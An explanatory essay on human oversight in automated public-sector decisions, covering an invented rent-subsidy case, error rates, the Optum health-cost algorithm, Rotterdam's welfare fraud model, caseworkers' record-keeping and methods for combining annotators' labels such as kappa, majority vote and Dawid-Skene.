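# Humans in the Loop of Algorithmic Decisions: Data Labelling, Classification-Only Systems and Caseworker Approval

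## The steps of an automated decision and the people at each

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then makes. Welfare offices use it to check claims, employment services to allocate training places, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The software may apply fixed rules or a statistical model fitted to past cases. In many settings an official still approves the result, and agencies often point to this "human in the loop" as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

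By the time a file reaches the official for signature, though, other people have chosen what the software should predict, typed in the facts, supplied the examples and set the point at which a case counts as suspicious. The decision pipeline is this whole sequence, from the choice of what to predict to the final decision about a person. It is easiest to understand by following one file.

### One application, step by step

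In this invented example, Hanna Brandt applies to a city housing office for a rent subsidy. She works in hotel kitchens and changed employers in March.

Brandt's pipeline starts two years before she applies. The city loses money on subsidies to households that earn more than they declare, and a policy-maker, the head of the housing department, wants software to help find them. That goal is too vague for a computer, so the department chooses a prediction target: whether an investigator sent by the office would find undeclared income. Had it chosen to predict whether a household is missing a subsidy it has a right to, Brandt would have met a very different system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats formalising a problem as a policy intervention. That seems right, since the choice determines which of the office's possible mistakes the software can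 find.

When Brandt applies, a clerk creates her record. It holds her declared income of 1,150 euros a month, the figure from the tax office, the number of employers she has had in the past six months and a ticked box for "documents late". Each of these is an input, a recorded fact or judgement that the system uses to compute its result. The tick is a judgement. Brandt's payslip was late because the hotel's payroll office took three weeks to send it, but the form has no box for that reason. The tax figure is higher than her actual earnings because her old employer mistakenly reported her March wages twice.

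The model learns from the office's 8,000 old applications, each of which records whether an investigator found undeclared income. This verdict is the label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. The investigators are the annotators, although none of them thought of their work that way. Other organisations hire people specifically to read files and label them for training.

A data scientist chooses which inputs to use, fits a model to the labels and tests it on old applications it has not yet processed. The model then produces a score for each new application, here an estimated probability, which is 0.22 for Brandt's.

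*Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions* (2022) separates the prediction task, which ends with the score, from the decision task, which turns the score into an action. At the housing office, the decision task begins with a manager who has enough investigators for about 135 of the 1,000 applications that arrive each month. The manager therefore sets the cut-off, the score at which a case moves from one class to another, at 0.15. Brandt's score is above the cut-off, so her class is "high risk". By the model's estimate, she is far more likely to be honest than not, but the caseworker's screen shows her class without the score.

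Along with the class, the system gives a recommendation to hold the payment and send an investigator. (Some systems give only the class and leave the action to the official.) If the caseworker approves the recommendation, it becomes a decision. The caseworker can also reject it and pay Brandt at once. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. With forty files open that day, the caseworker approves. A supervisor later sees the case as one entry in the counts in a monthly table of flags and overrides.

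Brandt appeals. An appeals officer asks Brandt's former employer for the March payslip, finds the double entry and releases the money seven weeks after the rent was due.

The people in this example differ greatly in how many cases their decisions affect. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain for employment services. It distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who sets the goals and picks the algorithm, from the practical decision-maker, who rules on individuals. Here the head of the department is the strategic decision-maker and the caseworker is the practical one, and the two may never have spoken.

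### Counting the errors

Brandt's flag was a mistake. To learn how common such mistakes are, the office would have to compare its flags with the truth for every application, including those no investigator looked at. Real agencies can rarely do this. Suppose that for one month auditors check all 1,000 applications by hand and get the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
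| Undeclared income | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No undeclared income | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix. Brandt is one of the 95 false positives, the cases that the system wrongly flagged. The 10 false negatives are households with undeclared income that the system did not flag.

The table gives three error rates, each useful to a different person. An honest applicant wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged. This is the false positive rate, the share of honest applications that the system flags, which is 10% (95 / 950). The head of the department wants to know how much undeclared income gets through. The false negative rate gives the share of households with undeclared income that the system misses, which is 20% (10 / 50). The caseworker reviewing a flagged file needs to know how far to trust the flag. About 70% of all flags are wrong (95 / 135).

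The system has a false positive rate of 10%, but 70% of its flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of all applications that contain undeclared income, is only 5%. Honest applicants are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber four fifths of the others. If half of all applicants had undeclared income and the error rates stayed the same, the system would produce 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so only 11% of flags would be wrong. It is an understandable but serious mistake for a caseworker to hear that "the system wrongly flags one honest person in ten" and conclude that nine flags in ten are right.

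Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The system classifies 895 of the 1,000 applications correctly (89.5%), but software that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, makes the same point about spam filters in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* If 90% of messages are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate and useless.

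The table also implies a value judgement that perhaps nobody at the office made on purpose. For each household with undeclared income that the office misses, it wrongly holds 9.5 payments. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) uses the term cost ratio for this ratio of the two kinds of error. Whether 9.5 to 1 is tolerable depends on how seven weeks without a subsidy affect a household, which the table does not show.

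A confusion matrix that combines all groups can also hide differences between them. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, give an example with 63 invented insurance claims. A third of the men's claims and a third of the women's are fraudulent. The system flags 6 of the 28 honest claims from men and 6 of the 14 from women, so an honest woman is twice as likely as an honest man to face an investigation. Of the flagged claims, 46% of the men's and 75% of the women's are honest.

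### In the loop and on the loop

The term "human in the loop" now covers both the investigators who wrote the old verdicts and the caseworker who approved the hold, although they do different jobs.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" refers to people who help build a model. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods in which people prepare data, assign labels or give feedback during training. A typical procedure selects examples the model cannot recognise, has people label them, and retrains the model on the new labels. The aim is to make the model more accurate with less labelling work.

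In discussions of government and safety, "human in the loop" usually refers to a person who checks results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase's mixed meanings to three traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, a person who must authorise a consequential act; and in machine learning, a person whose responses serve as training material. A user of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, may now fill all three roles at once.

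The confusion matters because an agency can truthfully say that it has humans in the loop when those humans worked only on the training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would stop using the metaphor for decision systems. In robotics, where they find one of its earliest uses, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine, which forms a real loop. A benefit decision has no such return path. They suggest asking whether any "human in the loop" acts during learning or during decision-making, and they add that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. The phrase is too well established to disappear, but their question is a good one to ask when it is used.

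*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) further divides the people who act during decision-making by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. If Brandt's file waits until the caseworker acts, the caseworker is in the loop. If the office changes a setting so that every recommended hold takes effect after 48 hours unless somebody objects, the same caseworker is on the loop, and a hold on Brandt's file can take effect without the caseworker ever looking at it.

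"On the loop" means supervision without approval of each case, but sources differ on whether it includes periodic review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves the term for people who monitor a running system and intervene in exceptions, and places those who set objectives and review overall performance "over the loop". Baum and Laux count periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop. The housing office's supervisor, who reviews the monthly table, is over the loop under the first definition and on the loop under the second. This kind of review can change how the office treats later applicants, but it comes too late for Brandt.

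### Shaping a decision and overseeing it

Everyone in the pipeline shaped what happened to Brandt. The policy-maker's target, the clerk's tick, the old verdicts and the manager's cut-off all contributed to the result, and a different choice at any of these points might have spared her the hold. Overseeing a decision takes more than shaping it, because the person must be able to notice that something is wrong and have the power to correct it.

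Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power, meaning an action that makes a real difference. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and they call it a pseudo-option. The person also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it. The other two conditions are self-control, which a bored or exhausted reviewer may lack, and fitting intentions, since a reviewer who does not care about wrong holds will not prevent any. Epistemic access lets a person notice an error and causal power lets them correct it, while self-control and fitting intentions determine whether they actually do so.

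Other definitions are based on the same pair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and says that intervention depends on both understanding and control. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise requires an operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

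Applied to the double entry in Brandt's tax record, the test gives a different answer for each person.

| Person | What they shape | Could they notice the double entry? | Could they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-maker | The prediction target | No, sees only totals | No, but can change the target for later applicants |
| Clerk | The inputs | Yes, by comparing payslips with the tax figure | Yes, before the system computes a score |
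| Annotator | The labels | No, worked on other people's files | No |
| Data scientist | The model | Only as a pattern across many files | In the next version |
| Manager | The cut-off | No | No, but can move the cut-off for later applicants |
| Caseworker | The decision | Only if the payslips are on the screen and there is time to read them | Yes, by an override |
| Supervisor | Workloads and instructions | Only as a pattern in overrides | For later cases |
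| Appeals officer | The decision on appeal | Yes, with Brandt's evidence | Yes, after the harm |

The caseworker's row matters most in practice, and it begins with "only if" because caseworkers have the power to correct errors but may not notice them. Whether they notice depends on the screen, the number of files and their own habits, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A caseworker who receives only flagged files can correct some of the 95 false positives but, however careful, will never see the 10 false negatives.

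Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every file is part of the process, not its overseer. They define oversight as always coming from outside the process, so a caseworker who both approves files and oversees the process has two conflicting roles. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, and it is hard to square with the fact that the caseworker's approval is the last chance to stop a wrong hold before it starts. But they are right that a mandatory approval shows only that the process required the caseworker, not that the caseworker checked anything.

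Whether a recommendation counts as an error can also depend on the standard used to judge it. Tschiatschek and colleagues ran a simulation on a standard housing dataset in which the system's designer wanted predictions that were accurate but also independent of, among other things, the share of black residents in an area. Simulated officials then corrected more and more of the recommendations to match the recorded outcomes. Each correction was right according to the record, but on average the results moved further from the designer's second goal because the record carried the old bias. No real caseworkers took part, and the size of the effect varied widely between runs, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

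Brandt's double-counted wages are an easy case because everybody at the housing office would agree that the tax figure is wrong. A caseworker who waives the investigation for every kitchen worker with two employers is harder to judge. The caseworker could be correcting the system or departing from the policy, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the head of the department wanted the software to find.

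## Choosing what to predict and what to record

To use a model for a policy aim such as "help the patients who need it most" or "stop paying people who are not entitled", an office has to choose a quantity already in its records to represent that aim. The model then learns to predict this proxy rather than the aim itself. Brandt's housing office used an investigator's verdict as its proxy for undeclared income, which is only as reliable as the investigator's judgment. Problems arise when a proxy matches the aim less closely for some people than for others.

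### Cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems used commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They did not name the maker, but KFF Health News identified it as Optum in *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019).

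Health systems and developers turned the programme's aim into a prediction target in two steps. Nobody can measure in advance how much a patient would gain from a place in the programme, so health systems assumed that the sickest patients would gain most. Illness has no single measure either, so the developers predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. The software predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Both steps are defensible. Sick people cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and saving money was one of the programme's goals.

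The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with health. At the 97th percentile, the threshold at which the system automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Poverty, distance from clinics, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may all contribute to that gap. Because of it, an accurate forecast of spending made Black patients look healthier than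 they were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the target itself was responsible by training three new models in the same way and changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

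| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs means that the group selected for the programme accounts for about a quarter less spending, while its share of Black patients nearly doubles. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the programme is for, so the people who run it should decide, rather than a data scientist comparing accuracy figures.

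For patients scoring above the 55th percentile, the system showed the patient's own doctor further information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score levels would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%. The researchers credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, which may be generous, since their own test could not distinguish the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% from chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the comparison does not cleanly test the doctors' judgement, but it gives little sign that their review was much of a safeguard.

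The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The study's figures describe the product as it worked in the mid-2010s.

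### Why more inputs can make things worse

When a model is trained on a proxy target, adding inputs can make it worse at predicting the real outcome. The common advice to include every available input and let training determine which ones matter is therefore risky in such cases, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024). Their main example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but has data only on who gets arrested again.

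Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer of them. If the district has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime, because the person in the heavily policed district gets a higher score despite being less likely to offend.

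In general, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. Suppose that, among people who are alike on X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. Then, for a model that is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller average squared error in predicting Y. An office can calculate how Z relates to the proxy from its own files, but not how Z relates to the true outcome, because it uses the proxy precisely where it lacks data on that outcome. Someone therefore has to judge how the records came about, however much data the office has.

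### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam, by contrast, used almost all the data it had. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture built and the city took over in 2018. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED examined the model in detail. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* gives the technical account, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) republishes the main story.

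Gemeente Rotterdam, the municipality, described two purposes for its re-examinations. Officials were to check whether payments were lawful, and to go over the recipient's situation with them to find out whether they needed support. The model estimated only the risk that payments were unlawful, so a recipient who followed every rule and badly needed help might never reach the top of its list.

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, labelling each "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. According to the city, many breaches happen because recipients must immediately report small changes in their income or household through a process that many of them do not understand.

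The merged label might do for sending out correction letters, but it is a poor basis for sending investigators to people's homes. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes early, so that nobody received too much or too little for long, and for that purpose the cause of an overpayment doesn't matter. Some of the people the model selected got more than a request for bank statements, though. Investigators visited their homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

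The training cases were also unrepresentative. They came from random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all men in one postcode, and the city knew the outcome only for people it had chosen to investigate. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients picked at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

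The 315 inputs included sex, district, language, the length of a person's last relationship and the number of emails sent to the city. Of these, 54 came from caseworkers' own assessments, including remarks on appearance and attitude and a view of the person's ability to convince others. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) found that hardly any inputs described behaviour. The list omitted how much benefit a person had received and whether they met the legal conditions for it. The number of days for which an official had excused someone from job-hunting on medical grounds ranked thirteenth in importance. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who read the list with some knowledge of Dutch welfare history could have spotted the problem before launch. That is surely true of many of the inputs, though an importance ranking does not show whether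 an input raises or lowers a given person's score.

The model combined the inputs through 500 decision trees. A decision tree assigns each person a number based on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here up to nine. Each new tree corrects errors left by earlier trees, and the model adds the numbers and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because the answer to one question determines which question comes next, the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. The city then ranked all recipients by score, referred the top tenth for investigation and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year.

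By Rotterdam's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If 100 random checks find 21 people in breach, 100 checks guided by the model would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated even though they were not in breach. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

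### Changing one input at a time

Rotterdam refused to give the journalists the training data and sent them charts of each input instead, but the code behind the charts happened to contain the actual rows, without names.

Lighthouse Reports had both the data and the model, so it could test how a single input affected the score. To measure the effect of sex, the team made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and ran the model on both. Each person's two records were otherwise identical, so any difference in the score came from that input. Some inputs cannot sensibly change alone. For example, a person recorded as having no children cannot also be recorded as having two. The team found more than 130 such links and changed the linked inputs together.

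The method separates an input's own effect from the effects of factors that tend to occur with it. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the team recorded everyone as a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things parents have in common, such as relationship histories. Language had a larger effect, with people 2.2 times as likely to be above the high-risk line when every language input was set to poor Dutch as when every one was set to good Dutch.

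The team also invented people and changed their details step by step. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number meant a higher risk and ranks above 27,000 could lead to an investigation. Making him a migrant who spoke Arabic and not Dutch moved him up 3,396 places, and putting him in a shared flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood added 5,245, which brought him to 25,456. A caseworker's doubt that he would find work added another 3,290 and took him past 27,000. The ranks are approximate, because the team had to reconstruct the full ranking from the average and spread of the city's scores, but they give an idea of how much a caseworker's opinion could change someone's rank.

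The experiment was limited because Rotterdam withheld the labels, so nobody outside the city could calculate false positive rates for parents or for people with poor Dutch. Higher scores for a group might reflect either more breaches or where investigators had looked before. The copies also contained some improbable people, such as pensioners with toddlers, and the team tested only the last version of a model that the city retrained every year. These limits don't affect the finding about how that version used its inputs, and Rotterdam accepted that finding.

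Rotterdam's audit office had already warned in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the safeguards were insufficient. Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) told councillors that it had last used the algorithm in 2021 and had paused work on a successor.

### What caseworkers leave out of the file

Rotterdam's caseworkers unknowingly wrote some of the data behind a fraud score. Their manual did not mention that their comments fed the score, or that the software converted any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. As a result, "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows desire to achieve results", and caseworkers had no way of seeing how their comments affected the score.

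Caseworkers who know that a model is coming may write less. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed seven caseworkers at a Danish job centre that planned to predict long-term unemployment. Danish law had two main categories for people on cash benefits. Those who could take a full-time job within three months were "ready to work", and everyone with problems beyond unemployment was "ready for activation measures". One man who had been without a job for eight years counted as ready to work because the medical documents needed to change his category were missing.

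The caseworkers also described cases within each category as "light", "heavy" or "best", and used these words to share out files and choose whom to invite to courses. One caseworker had a client, whom the researchers call Lene, who found it hard to get up in the morning. The law required Lene to apply for two jobs a week, but the caseworker asked for two a fortnight and did not report her for sanctions.

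The caseworkers kept these words out of the file because citizens have a right to read their records, and they did not want anyone to find themselves described as "heavy". They also thought that outsiders would misread words that colleagues understood, and worried that a label would remain after the behaviour had stopped. One had taken over a client whom a colleague had called aggressive and found that he was not. The prospect of a predictive model made them even more reluctant to record such words. The model's developers found that the most common recorded reason for ending a person's category was "other" or a change to another category, so the decisions they were trying to learn from often had no written explanation.

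Seven people in one office cannot show how common this is, but their reasons are good and would occur to many officials. Still, leaving context out of the file can harm clients. If Lene's caseworker leaves, the successor will see a client who is "ready to work" and has missed half her applications. Without the missing context, the obvious next step is a sanction. Brandt's unexplained late payslip was the same kind of problem. Not writing down "heavy" spares the citizen an insult, but it also leaves them unable to dispute a judgement that affects how the office treats them.

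That is a strong case for writing things down, and Rotterdam is the hardest test of it. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how a caseworker might note signs of low self-esteem because the person seemed vulnerable, and the model would treat the comment as grounds for suspicion. The note could have helped a colleague who read it, but the software discarded the words and the model's target was rule-breaking, so as an input the note could only change the person's place in the queue for investigation.

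I think the argument for recording context still holds, but only for context that a person will read. An office can keep explanations in the file but out of the model, and it can tell staff which fields are used to calculate a score.

Individual caseworkers cannot solve the problem by leaving comment fields blank. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch tended to have fewer comments in fields such as "attitude", and that these blanks slightly raised the score of the invented migrant worker. A Rotterdam caseworker who left the field empty out of kindness could therefore have done the same harm as one who filled it in.

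## How human labels become the standard a system learns

A caseworker's comment, or the lack of one, changes one person's score, but a wrong label can change everyone's because training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible. Developers also test the finished model against such labels, so the tests will not reveal a mistake repeated throughout the labels.

The labels at Brandt's housing office were old verdicts, and only one investigator had judged each household, so nobody knows how often a second investigator would have reached a different conclusion. Organisations that commission labels usually ask several people to label each example, which lets them measure how much people disagree.

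### From a guideline to a final label

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, describe every step of one such project, a dataset for detecting sexism in YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They began with written guidelines, which defined sexism to include insults, stereotypes, discrimination and excuses for harming women. The definition also covered "benevolent" sexism, flattering remarks that still give women a lesser role, which a narrower definition would have left out.

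The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. In the first pilot round, anyone living in the right country could take part, and some people's answers were far from everyone else's. The researchers then also required annotators to have been born in the country and to hold its nationality. After three pilot rounds, they chose two men and one woman for each dialect, all aged 20 to 31. The stricter rule makes sense for a dataset about how a community judges sexism, but the researchers narrowed who counted as part of that community because some people's answers were unusual.

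Three people judged each comment separately. To catch careless work, the researchers mixed in 450 comments with obvious answers, and every annotator got at least 95% of these right. The annotators still disagreed on 34% of the full set of 6,731 comments. One annotator in the Moroccan group labelled 33% of the comments sexist, while another using the same guidelines labelled 55% sexist.

The final label was the one chosen by at least two of the three annotators. A comment with two votes for "sexist" then looks the same as one with three, and a model that gives the dissenting annotator's label is scored as wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga also published the individual votes. Only one of the five earlier Arabic datasets they list was published with individual votes.

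### Measuring agreement with kappa

The share of examples on which people agree, like overall accuracy, can be high simply because one answer is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two readers label 100 old files from the housing office.

| | Reader B: suspicious | Reader B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: suspicious | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reader A: fine | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

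They agree on 85 files, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.85. If each reader had kept their own number of "suspicious" labels but assigned them at random, both would have said "suspicious" on 3% of files (0.20 × 0.15) and "fine" on 68% (0.80 × 0.85). The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.71.

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If they had found about half the files suspicious, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

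Correcting for chance agreement matters in real data too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement figures for 40 datasets. All annotators agreed on 75% of posts in an English hate speech dataset and 69% in a Moroccan Arabic one, but kappa was only 0.28 for the English posts, compared with 0.65 for the Arabic ones. Only about 9% of the English posts counted as hate, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement on them. For three or more annotators, researchers often use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.53 for the Arabic sexism data.

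Kappa measures consistency, so it cannot detect an error that labellers share. Two investigators with the same prejudice could have a kappa of 1. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, adds that a project can raise its agreement score by removing the people or labels that diverge. A rise in kappa may therefore mean either that the guidelines became clearer or that the dissenters left.

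### Majority vote and Dawid-Skene

When annotators disagree, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Majority vote counts everyone equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable, and it does so without knowing any of the right answers. One common way to run it starts by treating the majority's answers as provisionally true. It then

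1. estimates how often each annotator departs from the provisional answers,
2. recalculates the probability of each answer for each file, with more weight on annotators who have low error rates, and
3. repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, because a reader may miss many real cases but rarely accuse anyone wrongly. The example below uses one rate per reader to keep the arithmetic short.

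In each of two hypothetical offices, readers A, B and C label 100 files, and C labels them all correctly. A and B make unrelated mistakes in the first office, but in the second they share a false belief, such as that any kitchen worker with two employers is hiding income.

| | Unrelated slips | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 49 | 70 |
| A alone disagrees | 21 | 5 |
| B alone disagrees | 21 | 5 |
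| C alone disagrees | 9 | 20 |
| Correct labels from majority vote | 91 | 80 |
| Correct labels from Dawid-Skene | 100 | 80 |
| Dawid-Skene's estimate of C's error rate | 0% | 22% |

In the first office, A and B happen to make the same mistake on nine files, so majority vote gets all nine wrong even though C labelled them correctly. Dawid-Skene gets all nine right. A and B agree with each other on 58 files, but each agrees with C on 70, and the best explanation is that C is reliable and the other two are not. The method therefore gives C's label more weight than A's and B's combined.

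In the second office, A and B agree on 90 files, and each agrees with C on only 75. The same calculation estimates an error rate of about 5% for A and B, although each is wrong on 25 files, and it ranks C as the least accurate of the three. It overrules C on the same 20 files as majority vote does. A manager who used these estimates to drop the weakest annotator would dismiss C, the only one who was always right.

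Majority vote discards the correct minority's label whenever most annotators make the same mistake on a file. Dawid-Skene can correct this if their mistakes are unrelated, but if the annotators share a prejudice, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Published simulations mostly concern the first kind of office. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item and a pool of twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. Majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels, and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2%. Dawid-Skene's advantage grew to between 9 and 11 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. It shrank to about 3 points without the two adversarial annotators.

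Estimating annotators' error rates also requires enough labels from each annotator. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) found that a plain vote beat a method based on estimated error rates on a set of online comments. They attributed this to the annotators being reliable but having each labelled only a few comments.

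*A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) gives a condition under which a large crowd's majority vote will find a rare class: enough annotators must be good at recognising that class in particular. A crowd that is excellent at spotting honest applications could still label most of the 5% with undeclared income as honest.

### Does majority voting discriminate?

Munir and colleagues call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and write that it typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, but experiments from 2026 support a narrower claim.

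Majority voting can widen a gap between groups. If three readers each independently flag 50% of the borderline files from one district and 60% of equally suspicious files from another, the majority flags 50% and 65%, so the readers' shared lean grows from 10 points to 15. Singer and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such leans can add up. In their simulation of mostly competent annotators, majority vote exaggerated the difference between groups when fewer than about 15 people labelled each item. With larger crowds, the gap in the labels approached the true gap. Many datasets have only three labels per item, well within the range where voting can exaggerate the difference.

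Whose view becomes the standard depends on whom the project hired. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined people who rated material as safe or unsafe, and found that most demographic groups consistently judged certain items unsafe that the majority had called safe. The groups closest to the majority were Generation Z, people with degrees, women and white people, who were also the most numerous in that pool. Following the majority still overrules minorities, but it does not always favour the same people, since women came closer to setting the standard in this pool than men did. Recruiting differently may do more good than a new formula for combining ratings.

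*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three annotators of each post disagreed on almost half of the training examples. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three found the post objectionable and disagreed only on whether it was hateful or merely offensive. Annotators who disagreed on this had often highlighted the same words as their reason. They had apparently read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds for hate speech, which is good evidence against carelessness. However, the dataset does not record who the annotators were, so it cannot support the title's implication that the outvoted ones belonged to a minority.

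The charge of discrimination is justified where the outvoted annotators differ systematically from the rest. An office can check this only if it knows who its annotators are and keeps each one's answers.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

*Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main positions on disagreement between labellers. In the traditional view, each example has one right answer, so disagreement is error, and a project should reduce it with clearer guidelines and resolve the rest by voting. In the newer view, some questions have several defensible answers, and a dataset should keep the spread of answers because it is informative.

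Their own students graded how much hair was visible in photographs of skin lesions, choosing between none, some and a lot. Most recognised that personal interpretation had affected their answers, yet many asked for clearer guidelines. The researchers suspect that these students had not yet accepted disagreement as legitimate. But the students may have been right to ask, since "some" and "a lot" are vague and a rule based on the share of skin covered would settle many disputes.

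Each view suits some labels. Brandt's employer either reported her March wages twice or did not, but there is no single answer to whether a payslip that arrives three weeks late makes her "uncooperative" until somebody writes a rule.

Researchers preserve disagreement between annotators in two main ways. They can train the model on the distribution of votes, called a soft label, so that a comment two of three annotators marked as sexist has a target of two-thirds for "sexist". Or they can train the model to predict each annotator's answer separately.

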